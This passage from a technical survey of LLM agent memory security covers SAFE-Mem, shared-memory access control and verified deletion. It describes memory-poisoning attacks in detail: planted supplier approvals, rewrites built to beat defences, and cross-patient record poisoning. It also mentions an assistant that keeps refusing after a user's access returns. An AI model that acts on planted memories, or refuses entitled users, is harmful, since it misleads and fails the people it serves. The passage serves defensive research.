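4. Another colleague asks which supplier to use. This request needs a preference, so SAFE-Mem keeps the claim out of the prompt.
5. An employee forwards the invoice and asks the assistant to pay it. The request needs a permission, and SAFE-Mem again withholds the claim.

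In the last step, SAFE-Mem removes a false reason for paying but doesn't necessarily stop the payment. The assistant might still pay because an employee asked it to. SAFE-Mem has a second check that looks in tool calls for identifiers, such as account numbers, that don't appear in the user's request. If such an identifier comes only from memories below the required level, SAFE-Mem refuses the call. An account number in the employee's request would pass this check, so the company would still need an action gate that compares the payee with the finance department's list.

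### When a user asks the agent to remember something

People often give an agent their own instructions together with outside material. Alice might write "Remember that we only buy EU-hosted services" and paste in the password manager review for the assistant to summarise. By default, a claim takes the lowest authority of any material in the language model's input during extraction. If the input contained both her sentence and the review, her rule would count only as a description.

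To avoid this, a language model reads only Alice's sentences to determine whether she is asking the assistant to keep something, and if so, what kind of thing. SAFE-Mem then extracts the claim from her words, with the review excluded from the input. Here it stores her requirement as a rule with her authority. The hidden line about LockNest is also an instruction to remember something, but it has no effect because it is part of the page.

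Alice could also ask the assistant to remember the settings in an attached document. Her request raises the authority of the claims it refers to, but only as far as the kind of memory she asked for allows. If she asks the assistant to remember a preference, nothing in the document can become a permission. SAFE-Mem records the link between the claim and her request, so someone can later see who endorsed it.

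SAFE-Mem applies the default rule to the agent's own answers when it stores them in memory. If the agent had a description in its context when it wrote an answer, SAFE-Mem stores that answer as a description too.

### Results on MPBench and LoCoMo

Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem mainly on MPBench, the set of test cases that Dash and colleagues built for their study. It pairs users' requests with documents, emails, web pages and tool results. Li and colleagues loaded 3,241 attack cases and 2,999 benign cases into one principal's memory. They then measured three things:

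- Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent's later answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. Merely reporting what a document stated did not count.
- Recall is the share of 249 explicit requests to remember something that the agent later answered with the right content.
- Restraint covers 2,607 benign cases in which a document suggested something about the user. It is the share in which the agent did not go on to assert this as a fact.

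SAFE-Mem was compared with TMA-NM, MemLineage and A-MemGuard, among others. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), A-MemGuard produces a line of reasoning from each retrieved memory, discards memories whose reasoning disagrees with the consensus, and stores the failures as lessons for later.

The table gives results on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. Its last column shows accuracy on LoCoMo, which tests recall over long conversations and contains no attacks.

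| Defence | Attack success | Recall | Restraint | LoCoMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 35.1% | 50.2% |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1% | 70.3% | 42.1% | 38.1% |
| MemLineage | 24.6% | 72.3% | 35.3% | 50.1% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 9.6% | 94.7% | 50.2% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 86.3% | 48.4% | 61.3% |

SAFE-Mem and TMA-NM stopped almost the same share of attacks, but SAFE-Mem remembered about nine times as many of the things users had asked it to keep. Most of those requests arrived with outside material. Li and colleagues applied TMA-NM strictly, withholding every memory derived from such material, so the users' own instructions were withheld too.

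Louck tested a slightly different version of TMA-NM, which lets the agent use untrusted memories in its answers and checks only consequential actions. Louck's finding that TMA-NM blocked no legitimate actions is therefore consistent with its recall of 9.6 percent here. When Li and colleagues applied TMA-NM more loosely, checking only values that mattered for security, 39.4 percent of attacks still succeeded. MemLineage also did poorly because it is designed to block sensitive tool calls, while this test scored answers.

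SAFE-Mem does much worse on restraint than on resisting planted claims. In about half of the benign cases, the agent still asserted something about the user that a document had only suggested.

Attack success also fell on the other three models:

| Model | No defence | A-MemGuard | TMA-NM | SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 41.0% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 7.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
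| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

TMA-NM stopped more attacks than SAFE-Mem on all three, but its recall was only 2 to 10 percent, compared with 83 to 86 percent for SAFE-Mem. Employees using TMA-NM would have to repeat most of their instructions, though a company that cared only about stopping attacks might still prefer it.

SAFE-Mem's LoCoMo results reflect its memory more than its security. The memory stores extracted claims and people's original sentences, and it can put short passages of the original text in the prompt. The other defences used a simpler memory that retrieved four extracted facts. With nothing withheld, SAFE-Mem's memory scored 64.9 percent on GPT-5.6-terra, so the admission test reduced accuracy by 3.6 points. SAFE-Mem also improved LoCoMo accuracy on the other models, by 15.1 points on GPT-4o-mini and by about 3 points on Haiku and Qwen.

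On LongMemEval, another memory test, GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy rose from 45.2 to 58.2 percent with SAFE-Mem, but its accuracy on questions about a user's preferences fell from 33.3 to 16.7 percent. There were only 30 such questions, though they are the type a personal assistant needs to get right.

### Storing poisoned claims without using them

SAFE-Mem is not designed to keep poisoned claims out of memory. On GPT-5.6-terra, the agent with SAFE-Mem stored the poisoned claim in 38.0 percent of attacks, compared with 21.9 percent for the undefended agent. But the claim reached the prompt for the later request in only 1.1 percent of attacks with SAFE-Mem, compared with 30.2 percent without a defence.

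This helps recall because SAFE-Mem doesn't have to classify a claim as malicious or safe before storing it, as a write gate that refuses suspicious content does. It keeps both the supplier's prices and its claim of approval, and determines how each may be used when a request arrives. The user's own instructions are also more likely to reach the prompt, because SAFE-Mem includes only the four most relevant claims and an inadmissible planted claim can't take one of those places.

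An experiment with the admission test switched off supports this explanation. Recall on Haiku fell from 84.3 to 71.1 percent, about the same as for the undefended agent. Attacks succeeded 28.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for the undefended agent, which has a simpler memory. Without the test, SAFE-Mem's memory would be more dangerous than an ordinary one, because its better retrieval of useful information also makes it better at retrieving poison.

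Li and colleagues also tested putting inadmissible claims in the prompt, labeled as descriptions only. Attack success rose from 2.6 to 6.2 percent on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2 to 19.6 percent on GPT-4o-mini. A model may still act on a labeled claim, just as models sometimes ignored the pinned rules in Chen's experiments. Withholding the claim avoids this risk but reduces LoCoMo accuracy by about 3 points.

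The whole system made 18 to 20 percent more calls to language models than an undefended memory. A-MemGuard made 88 percent more.

### Attacks written with SAFE-Mem in mind

An attacker who knows how SAFE-Mem works might try to get a better label. Li and colleagues rewrote every MPBench attack in four ways. They signed the document in the account owner's name, added a request to remember the planted claim, presented the claim as mere background, or said it was consistent with existing policy.

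The added request was the most effective rewrite against undefended agents on two of the three models tested. On Haiku, it raised attack success from 10.9 to 30.9 percent without SAFE-Mem and from 1.5 to 2.1 percent with it. With SAFE-Mem, no rewrite raised attack success by more than 1.4 points on any model. No document raised one of its own claims above description in any run. The rewrites were fixed templates, however, and the tests did not include attackers who kept adjusting their text until something worked.

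The proof that rewording a document doesn't help is short. Every sentence from outside has description authority, and a claim takes the lowest authority among its sources. A claim's effective level can't exceed its authority. So unless a principal endorses it, a claim that draws on an outside sentence can't meet any request that needs more than a description, however the claim is worded and however many copies exist. The proof assumes that the channel records are correct.

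Repetition might be more of a problem for A-MemGuard, because enough copies of a false claim could become the consensus. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks against it succeeded 36.0 percent of the time with three copies of a claim and 68.1 percent with five. Li and colleagues attribute this to the copies outvoting the other memories, which is plausible, but their results don't establish it. Against an undefended agent, success also rose, from 45.1 percent with three copies to 76.5 percent with five. On GPT-5.6-terra, A-MemGuard did slightly better against five copies than against three.

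### What the labels depend on

The proof covers claims but not SAFE-Mem's interpretation of the request. If the model misclassifies a request that needs a permission as one that needs only a description, the supplier's claim becomes admissible. Li and colleagues labelled 150 requests and compared their labels with the models' answers. On whether a request needed more than a description, GPT-5.6-terra matched their labels 94.0 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 85.3 percent.

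In attacks meant to steal login details, GPT-4o-mini wrongly decided that a description was enough for 44.1 percent of the later requests, while GPT-5.6-terra never did. An attacker can't influence this decision by editing a document, because the model sees only the user's request. But a company that switches to a cheaper model could weaken the protection without changing any rule.

A model also decides whether the user has asked the agent to remember something. Li and colleagues report that it agreed with their own labels on 84.0 percent of 100 sentences. That would mean 16 disagreements, but they describe only four. The main results also depend on a model, since GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded. It agreed with the human labels on 83.5 percent of 200 answers. In most of its errors, it counted an attack as successful when the human did not, so the true success rates may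 be lower than those reported.

SAFE-Mem requires no authority for a description to answer a question about the state of the world, so the assistant can still use a false one. If the supplier's page falsely states that a competitor has gone out of business, the assistant may repeat this when someone asks whether the competitor is still trading. Li and colleagues accept that such falsehoods are outside SAFE-Mem's scope and suggest combining it with defences that examine content. The same applies to a principal's own mistakes, which keep the principal's full authority.

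Users can also give a false claim the authority it lacks. After reading the supplier's page, the assistant might offer to remember that the supplier is approved, and a busy employee might agree. SAFE-Mem would then treat the approval as the employee's own decision, up to the kind that the request names. The labels would correctly record who endorsed the claim, but not whether the employee had checked with the finance department.

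## One memory shared by several users

The busy employee who agreed to have the purchasing assistant remember the supplier's approval was a legitimate user. If the assistant keeps one memory for the whole company, that approval can resurface when a colleague asks it to pay an invoice. A filter for outside content would not flag the instruction, because it came from inside the company, but the employee had no right to approve suppliers for the finance department. Even legitimate contributors to a shared memory cannot grant rights over one another.

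Sharing also creates a confidentiality problem. A note may be true and rightly stored, but the next person who asks may not be entitled to see it. The governance layer therefore has to control who can read each item as well as whom that item can bind.

### What a common pool gives away

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with several agents usually either share all memory or give each agent its own store. Sharing all memory leaks private information, while separate stores prevent agents from learning from one another.

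Leaks happen because an ordinary memory search ranks notes by how closely their content matches the request. As *MAP-Graph* (2026) points out, a score computed from content alone can't show who may read a record. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe MemLeak, a study in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between synthetic users to this kind of pooled search. The search returned other users' entries, and any one of three changes blocked that path:

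- partitioning the store, so that a search covers only one user's entries;
- filtering entries by an ownership label;
- checking the owner of each returned entry before it reaches the model.

All three depend on correct ownership records. Partitioning is the simplest, but it rules out useful sharing. Checking the returned entries leaves the pool intact, but the model may receive very little if most of the top results belong to other users.

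An agent doesn't always misuse another user's data when it leaks into the prompt. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested a customer-service agent on 115 retail tasks, with notes from 910 earlier sessions. In 86 tasks, the five most relevant notes included another customer's record. Yet the agent accessed another customer's data in only one task per condition, the same as when it had no memory. The paper describes this result as a boundary of the problem, not as evidence that such memory is safe.

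Other tests show a clearer drawback. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, a hybrid of private and shared memory raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9 to 65.5 percent and halved the number of messages between agents. But visibility violations, which expose information to people who shouldn't see it, rose from 11.0 to 36.5 percent overall. The shared store caused most of the increase, and instructions to respect privacy did not eliminate it.

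### Permissions that change over time

Computer security has two standard ways to express who may read what. Role-based access control assigns each user a role, such as buyer or auditor, and attaches permissions to the role. Attribute-based access control tests a condition on attributes of the user, the item and the circumstances. For example, it could let buyers read a contract note only if the note belongs to their own department.

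*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) controls access by role. Owners control a workspace and its memory, stewards can edit its task specifications, and viewers can load and query it without changing the original. Roles are easy to administer, but each one applies to the whole workspace, so two notes in the same workspace can't have different access rules.

In *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), each memory has a permanent record of when it was created, which user contributed it, and which agents and resources were involved. This record contains the information needed for a permission check. The system also has two graphs that administrators can change at any time. One links users to the agents they may invoke, and the other links agents to the resources they may use, such as databases and tools.

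Let *A*(*u*, *t*) be the agents that user *u* may invoke at time *t*, and *R*(*a*, *t*) the resources that agent *a* may use. For a memory *m*, *A*(*m*) and *R*(*m*) are the agents and resources in its record. When agent *a* serves user *u*, it may read *m* only if

*A*(*m*) ⊆ *A*(*u*, *t*) and *R*(*m*) ⊆ *R*(*a*, *t*)

The user must still be allowed to invoke every agent that contributed to the memory, and the agent now answering must still have access to every resource behind it. Suppose the company with the purchasing assistant adopts this system:

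1. Maya asks the contracts agent whether the company overpays for boxes. The agent reads the contract database and a public price index, then stores a shared note: "We pay 5 cents a box above the market price." The note's record lists the contracts agent and both resources.
2. Tom may also invoke the contracts agent. When he asks it about packaging costs, the agent can answer from the note without querying the database again.
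3. Tom moves to a team that isn't allowed to see contracts, and an administrator removes the link between him and the contracts agent.
4. Tom asks the market agent, which can read only the price index, whether the company gets a good deal on boxes. The note fails both tests. Tom may no longer invoke the contracts agent, and the market agent has no access to the contract database.

Nobody had to find the note or change it. Anyone who knows the market price could use it to work out what the company pays, but a search for copied contract text would miss the note because it doesn't quote the contract.

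If the administrator later restores the link, Tom can read the note again through the contracts agent. Lin and colleagues also recommend testing this case, by comparing users who keep access, lose it, or lose and then regain it. An assistant that remembers its earlier refusal might keep refusing after the user is entitled to an answer.

The rule works only if each new memory inherits the provenance of the memories used to create it. Suppose the contracts agent uses Maya's note to draft a negotiating plan without reopening the database, and an administrator later cuts the agent off from that database. The agent can immediately no longer read the note. Rezazadeh and colleagues define *R*(*m*) as the resources accessed while the memory was being created, so unless the plan inherits the note's list of resources, the plan's list is empty. Because an empty set is a subset of every set, the agent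 could still read the plan and reveal the contract price.

### Deciding what to share

The system keeps a private memory for each user alongside the shared memory, each with its own write policy. In the experiments, GPT-4o wrote the entries for both. It was prompted to record information useful to the individual user in private memory and generally applicable knowledge, without user-specific details, in shared memory. The system then returned permitted entries word for word.

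A fixed rule therefore controlled who could read shared entries, while GPT-4o determined what was fit to share. If GPT-4o left a personal detail in an entry, anyone with access to the right agents and resources could read it. *AIM* (2026), a later system, also classifies memories automatically and enforces the labels when it searches its index, so a wrong label could expose personal details there too. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) argues that a deployed shared memory would also need users' consent before sharing their experience, and a way for them to inspect what it has learned from them.

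Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three experiments, which mainly measured how much work sharing saves:

- Five users with full access asked questions about 609 news articles, divided among six specialist agents. When half the questions were common to all users, sharing reduced calls to the article databases by up to 61 percent compared with separate memories. Average accuracy stayed above 90 percent.
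- Four users with different roles worked on 200 invented business projects, and only the strategy director could consult every agent. Sharing again reduced calls to resources. The questions had no reference answers, so the researchers did not measure accuracy.
- Five users repeated the same 100 science questions while the researchers granted permissions and then revoked them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and the logs showed users reaching only the agents and resources they were currently allowed to use.

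Only the third experiment tested revocation, and its evidence about memory is indirect. A log of permitted calls doesn't show whether an answer contained information remembered from a forbidden source. The fall in accuracy suggests that old memories did not fully make up for the lost access, but the researchers didn't plant secrets and try to extract them. They describe the system as having "provable adherence" to its policies but acknowledge that its language models may occasionally breach them.

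### GateMem's tests of who is asking

*GateMem* (2026) includes attempts to extract protected information. It contains 91 invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with an average of 13 people and 223 turns each. Someone whose identity the system has confirmed asks the assistant a question at 2,218 points in these histories. Of these questions, 727 test access control, 728 test whether authorised people get complete answers, and 763 test whether the assistant respects requests to forget.

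In the medical histories, for example, a relative may be allowed to know when a patient's appointment is but not the patient's test results or medication. The assistant passes an access test only if it refuses or gives a suitably redacted answer, without disclosing the protected facts. Some questions approach those facts indirectly or claim to come on someone else's behalf. The overall score is

*U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*)

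where *U* is the share of legitimate questions answered properly, *A* the share of access tests failed and *F* the share of forgetting tests failed. An assistant that refuses everyone scores zero, because *U* is zero. With 90 percent on *U* and 10 percent failures on each of the other measures, the score would be about 0.73. *A* is somewhat broader than a leak rate, since an assistant also fails if it falsely claims to have no memory of a protected fact, even though it discloses nothing.

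GateMem compared six memory designs on six language models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No design did well on all three measures. Putting the whole history into the prompt often gave the best overall score but used many more tokens. Designs that searched a store or kept separate memory records used fewer tokens in some settings, but still disclosed information to the wrong people.

The design that exposed everything to the model and relied on it to decide what to disclose often did best, probably because GateMem's permissions change in ordinary conversation. For example, a patient may tell the assistant to stop sharing a medical fact with a relative. If a search finds the fact but misses that later remark, the model receives outdated permission. Collaborative Memory would avoid this only if a person or program updated its graphs to reflect the remark. GateMem did not test that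 system, so it is unclear whether explicit graphs would do better when permissions change in conversation.

### Planting another patient's record

GateMem's access tests measure what an assistant discloses, but a user of a shared memory can also do harm by writing to it. Li and colleagues tested this with EHRAgent, which answers questions about patient records by writing and running code. All its users share one memory. An attacker with an ordinary account asks questions that plant misleading reasoning in that memory. When another user later asks about one patient, the agent retrieves the planted entries and looks up a different patient.

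The attacker here is a principal, so labels that only separate users from web pages are not enough. SAFE-Mem's scope label limits each user's authority to that user. The researchers ran EHRAgent on GPT-4o-mini with a public set of hospital records. In the table, the middle column gives the share of attacks in which code for the wrong patient ran. The last column gives the share of memories retrieved for harmless questions that the defence removed.

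| Defence | Attacks executed | Useful memories removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0.0% |
| A-MemGuard | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| MemLineage | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| TMA-NM | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| Separate memory for each user | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| SAFE-Mem | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| SAFE-Mem without the scope check | 44.4% | 2.0% |

Separate memories and SAFE-Mem both stopped every attack, but separate memories removed most of what users could learn from one another, while SAFE-Mem kept nearly all of it. The last column counts memories, not correct answers, so it doesn't show how much worse the agent would answer with separate memories.

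The percentages are consistent with a sample of about 30 questions per defence. For example, 20 of 29 is 69.0 percent and 12 of 27 is 44.4 percent. The difference between 44.4 percent and zero is large enough to support the claim that the scope check mattered, but the sample is too small to show that MemLineage was worse than no defence.

SAFE-Mem did not keep the planted records away from the model. The agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4 percent of the victim's questions. This is probably because SAFE-Mem classified many of these questions as requests for a description, and it admits other users' entries for such requests.

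The protection came from SAFE-Mem's check on identifiers in tool calls. Suppose a doctor asks about patient 101, and planted entries lead the agent to write a query for patient 202. That number appears only in another user's entries, which SAFE-Mem marks as mere descriptions when the doctor is asking, so SAFE-Mem blocks the query before it runs.

A refusal protects the doctor from a wrong answer, but unless the agent tries again with the correct number, the attacker has still made the assistant useless for that question. The check also covers only identifiers, so a planted method that used the right patient number but selected the wrong hospital admission could pass if the call contained no suspicious identifier.

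SAFE-Mem also does not make the shared memory confidential. Its retrieval rule leaves descriptions open to every user, so an employee could ask what a colleague had told the assistant and get an answer. A hospital would need a separate rule for who may read the memory, such as the one in Collaborative Memory.

### Summaries with several owners

Read permissions on individual entries don't determine who may see a summary of them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent keeps a shared "playbook" of methods. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent records her preferred methods and settings. When a colleague later asks about the group's activities, a summary of the playbook may reveal her unpublished work, even though the colleague never asked for her notes.

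Lin and colleagues require a search to return only entries whose scope includes the person asking. They apply this requirement before the system combines entries, and call for a separate release check on anything derived from several of them. A cautious check would let someone read a summary *s* only if that person may read every entry behind it:

readers(*s*) = readers(*m*₁) ∩ readers(*m*₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(*m*ₙ)

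Collaborative Memory's rule would be similarly cautious if each summary inherited the agents and resources of all its sources. But every added source can shrink the audience, so a summary covering ten departments might be readable only by a director. The check would also forbid some summaries that people write to share more widely than the sources. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, for instance, suggests letting a project manager's agent see an overview of a developer's work without access to the code changes.

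To allow such an overview, someone has to decide that it doesn't reveal what the restricted entries contain, which is hard to judge from the overview alone. Suppose two buyers each negotiate a discount with the packaging supplier, and the assistant stores only the average, 8 percent. An employee from another department can't tell what either buyer got, but the buyer who got 6 percent can work out that the other got 10. Removing personal details, as Collaborative Memory's prompt for shared entries does, wouldn't prevent this, because the leak depends on what the reader already knows.

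An assistant could instead write a new summary for each request, using only the entries that the person asking may read. This would require additional model calls, and two colleagues might get different accounts of the same project. But the next summary would automatically reflect any change in permissions, whereas a stored summary would have to be withheld or rebuilt whenever a reader lost access to one of its sources.

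## Deleting and undoing what an agent remembers

A summary can remain after a reader loses access to one of the entries it was based on, or after a user asks the assistant to delete one. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. That evening, the assistant stores a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code. A week later, it uses the summary to write a profile of her. If she then asks it to forget her message, deleting the message removes only one of four copies.

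### Where deleted content survives

The storage software makes more copies. A database may leave deleted text in its file until something overwrites it, a search index may hide an entry instead of removing it, and backups keep everything. Ameur and colleagues tested this with mem0, an open-source memory library. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, and it wrote 11 memories from them. They then searched for memories about the secrets and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files, partly because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

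Deleted content can also remain in forms that don't look like memories. Lin and colleagues point out that summaries, pending plans and cached model state from a task in progress can still hold information after the long-term record of it is deleted. Learned procedures can retain it too. They describe a study by Shang and colleagues in which removing harmful skills from an agent's library restored little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from the harmful ones restored more, but not all of it.

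The purchasing assistant could have the same problem. If the finance department finds and deletes the note about the packaging supplier, the assistant may already have saved a routine for urgent orders that starts with that supplier, and its log may quote the note in full.

### The right to erasure

Deletion can be a legal duty. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies only in certain cases, such as when someone withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for using the data. It does not apply when the law requires the organisation to keep the data.

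The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so the definition doesn't depend on who wrote the text. If an assistant deletes a user's message but keeps its own summary that includes her door code, it still holds her personal data. Ameur and colleagues argue that the hard part of deleting from an agent's memory is erasing what the system inferred from a message.

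### Five requirements for a governed memory

Lin and colleagues propose a framework, Verifiable Memory Governance, that includes a way to check whether a memory system can do this. An evaluator first declares what counts as the memory, including any summaries, indexes, snapshots and logs. *M*ₜ is the content of that memory at time *t*, and *m* is any entry in it.

| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
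|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | src(*m*) ≠ ⊥ and auth(src(*m*), *m*, *w*(*m*)) = 1, for every *m* ∈ *M*ₜ | Every entry has a known source, and the policy in force at the time of writing, *w*(*m*), allowed that source to write it |
| Provenance visibility | Queryable(*m*) and LineageComplete(*m*), for every *m* ∈ *M*ₜ | An authorised auditor can trace every entry back to the original writes, through any summaries or merges |
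| Principal-scoped retrieval | *R*(*q*, *π*, *M*ₜ) ⊆ { *m* ∈ *M*ₜ : *π* ∈ scope(*m*) }, for every *q* and *π* | Whatever principal *π* asks, the search returns only entries whose scope includes *π* |
| Rollbackability | *L*(rollback(*M*ₜ, *s*)) = *P*ₜ(*L*(*M*ₛ)), for every recovery point *s* | Restoring the memory to time *s* gives the memory in use at that time, minus anything that today's deletions and permissions exclude |
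| Verified forgetting | Pr[Exposeₓ(*q*, *F*ₓ(*M*ₜ)) = 1] ≤ *ε*, for every deletion target *x* | After the system deletes *x*, a test question *q* recovers it with a probability of at most *ε* |

Write authorisation shows only that the policy allowed a write, so even the supplier's false claim could be authorised. Lin and colleagues therefore call for separate checks on whether a stored value is true and whether it may justify an action.

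Verified forgetting is a statistical claim. The evaluator fixes *ε* and the set of test questions in advance, and confirms that the same questions could recover the content before the deletion. If 100 random questions all fail to recover the door code afterwards, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The result does not cover kinds of questions the evaluator left out.

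An agent that stored nothing would meet the first three requirements automatically, because there would be no entries to break them. Lin and colleagues therefore add a condition that the memory must stay useful:

*U* ≥ *u*min > *U*∅

*U* is the agent's score on permitted tasks that depend on memory, and *u*min is a pass mark the evaluator sets beforehand. *U*∅ is the same agent's score with the same tools but with its memory switched off. The pass mark has to be higher than *U*∅ so that an agent can't pass by looking everything up again.

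Lin and colleagues compared two published designs against the five requirements but have not tested a running system. They found that mem0's paper specifies no procedure for authorising writes or for rollback. The paper on MemOS, another memory system, describes provenance records, access scopes, snapshots and rollback, but the description alone doesn't show that these features work. Several of the survey's authors also worked on MemOS.

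### Restoring a snapshot without undoing later deletions

Rollback and deletion can work against each other. Suppose the company saves a snapshot of the purchasing assistant's memory every Monday:

1. Monday's snapshot includes an employee's home address, which the assistant needed for a delivery.
2. On Tuesday the employee asks the assistant to forget the address, and it does.
3. On Wednesday the assistant stores the supplier's false claim.
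4. On Thursday the company discovers the claim and restores Monday's snapshot.

Rolling back to Monday's content removes the false claim but also restores the deleted address. The term *P*ₜ in the rollback requirement keeps the address deleted by applying Thursday's deletions and permissions to Monday's content. It also blocks people who have lost access since Monday, such as Tom, who moved to a team that may not see contracts.

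To apply *P*ₜ, the system needs a record of its deletions that survives the restoration. An identifier for each deleted entry is enough, so the record doesn't have to contain the address. But the snapshot may also hold a delivery summary that mentions the address, and the system can find that summary only if the snapshot includes provenance links.

Restoring the whole memory also discards everything useful the assistant learned after Monday. Lin and colleagues describe a more selective method, in which a program traces what depended on the faulty memory, recomputes only those steps and keeps whatever has independent support. In tests, this used fewer resources than other repairs, but some faults came back.

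### How LinEra erases a source and its descendants

All these methods have to find the affected copies. LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues, makes these copies unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts every memory, and the key to a derived memory depends on the keys to everything that went into it.

LinEra keeps one master secret, *S*. For a source *o*, such as a user's message, the key is

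*k*(*o*) = *F*(*S*, *o*)

For a memory that the model wrote from parents *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the key is

*k*(*o*) = *H*(*k*(*p*₁), …, *k*(*p*ₙ), *F*(*S*, *o*))

*H* is a one-way function that mixes its inputs into a new key. *F* is a puncturable function, which means LinEra can alter *S* so that it no longer yields the value for one chosen item but still yields the values for all others.

When the user asks the assistant to forget her door code, LinEra punctures *S* at her message, after which nobody can compute the message's key. Computing the summary's key requires the message's key, and computing the profile's key requires the summary's, so the summary and profile also become unreadable. Copies in backups become unreadable too. With a million stored items, a typical deletion took about nine milliseconds.

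LinEra has to identify each memory's parents. Its stricter rule, which Ameur and colleagues call the sound rule, counts everything in the model's context at the time of writing as a parent. A looser rule counts only the three items closest in meaning to the new memory. FORGE makes the same cautious assumption as the sound rule about what influenced a model's message.

In the largest test, the researchers planted 71 secrets in LoCoMo's ten long conversations, and the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote memories of the conversations. The researchers had each system forget the messages containing the secrets, then played an attacker who had every file and the current keys. The table counts the secrets for which the attacker recovered the exact detail or at least the topic.

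| Method | Secrets exposed, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each entry | 67 |
| LinEra, three closest parents | 13 |
| LinEra, everything in context | 0 |

Separate keys protected the deleted messages themselves. The 67 exposures all came from memories that the model had written after reading those messages.

The guarantee has limits. If the user repeated her code in a second message, forgetting the first leaves the code in the second. LinEra also can't erase copies that had already left the system, or memories written by a tool that bypasses its records. Ameur and colleagues go too far when they claim that an operator can show that no key to the forgotten data exists anywhere. Their proof assumes that nobody kept the master secret from before the deletion, but an operator could have a copy in a backup.

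If the operator restores only the encrypted memories and keeps the current secret, deleted items stay unreadable, as *P*ₜ requires. However, LinEra's secret grows with each deletion. To shrink it, the operator re-encrypts the surviving memories under a new secret. Older backups then can't be used for recovery unless the operator also keeps the old secret.

### Why one deletion can erase so much

The sound rule also erases memories that used nothing from the forgotten message, just because the message was in the model's context when it wrote them. The number of such memories depends on how the agent writes them. Ameur and colleagues compared a memory writer that summarised whole sessions with one that extracted facts from four turns of conversation at a time. They then used LinEra to forget a random 1 percent of all turns.

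| | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average source turns behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories erased | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| F1 before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| F1 after forgetting | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| F1 after rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. The researchers asked only questions whose evidence had survived in the original conversation, so the fall from 27.8 to 13.8 comes entirely from memories that LinEra erased along with the forgotten ones. The score of 13.8 comes from a single run in which 63 percent of the memories disappeared, while 73.0 percent is an average over three runs.

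The cause is mostly arithmetic. If a memory draws on *f* source turns and the user forgets each turn with probability *p*, the memory survives only if all *f* turns do, which has a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

With *p* = 0.01, this is about 96 percent for 3.8 turns and about 16 percent for 181.5 turns. Applying the formula to each memory's own number of turns, instead of the average, predicts that the whole-session writer will lose 77.2 percent of its memories, close to the measured 73.0 percent.

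The number reaches 181 turns, far more than any session contains, because the whole-session writer also retrieved three earlier memories each time it wrote, and each of those drew on earlier sessions and memories. The four-turn writer retrieved none, so the two writers differ in both window length and retrieval. A recalculation on a smaller model's records helps separate these effects. Forgetting 1 percent of turns erased 74.8 percent of that model's memories, but would have erased only 18.9 percent if each memory had depended on its own session alone. Most of the damage therefore came from writing memories out of older memories, and the shorter window accounts for the rest of the difference between the writers.

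Short windows also have drawbacks. On two of the conversations, the smaller model needed 214 calls to write memories from four-turn windows, compared with 38 for whole sessions. Qwen2.5-7B also copied more of the secrets word for word (68 of 71, up from 60), so without LinEra's encryption, short windows leave slightly more secrets to find. An agent that never combines memories when it writes them has to connect them later, for example to notice that a supplier has been late three times this year.

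Rewriting the lost memories from what survived restored the scores for both writers. For whole sessions, this meant re-summarising 169 of the 272 sessions, which took 19 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. With mem0's default settings, forgetting two messages under LinEra left only 1 of 11 memories, because mem0 passes the last ten messages to its model whenever it writes. An operator who expects deletion requests would do better to change that setting first.

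### What research covers, and a pilot test

Few works address deleting or undoing what an agent remembers. Ding and colleagues labelled 435 works on agents with persistent state by the operations each one deals with, and a work could have several labels. Retrieval appears in 269 works, writing in 200, auditing in 88, forgetting in 66 and rollback in 27. None of the works reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it requires.

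Ding and colleagues did not collect every relevant work, and they present their counts as rough. But most of their later searches targeted work on governance and recovery, so the true imbalance may well be larger. The share of collected works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12 percent for 2023 to 46 percent for 2026.

They name five invariants, properties that should hold through every operation on an agent's memory:

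- **Authority monotonicity.** The permission behind a record may narrow over time but never silently widen, and an expired permission can't justify an action.
- **Scope non-expansion.** No operation may silently widen the set of users or tasks a record is for.
- **Deletion propagation.** Deleting a record also removes it from summaries, indexes, cached prompts and anything else derived from it.
- **Provenance preservation.** A summary may shorten the content but must keep enough of its history for someone to check and revise it.
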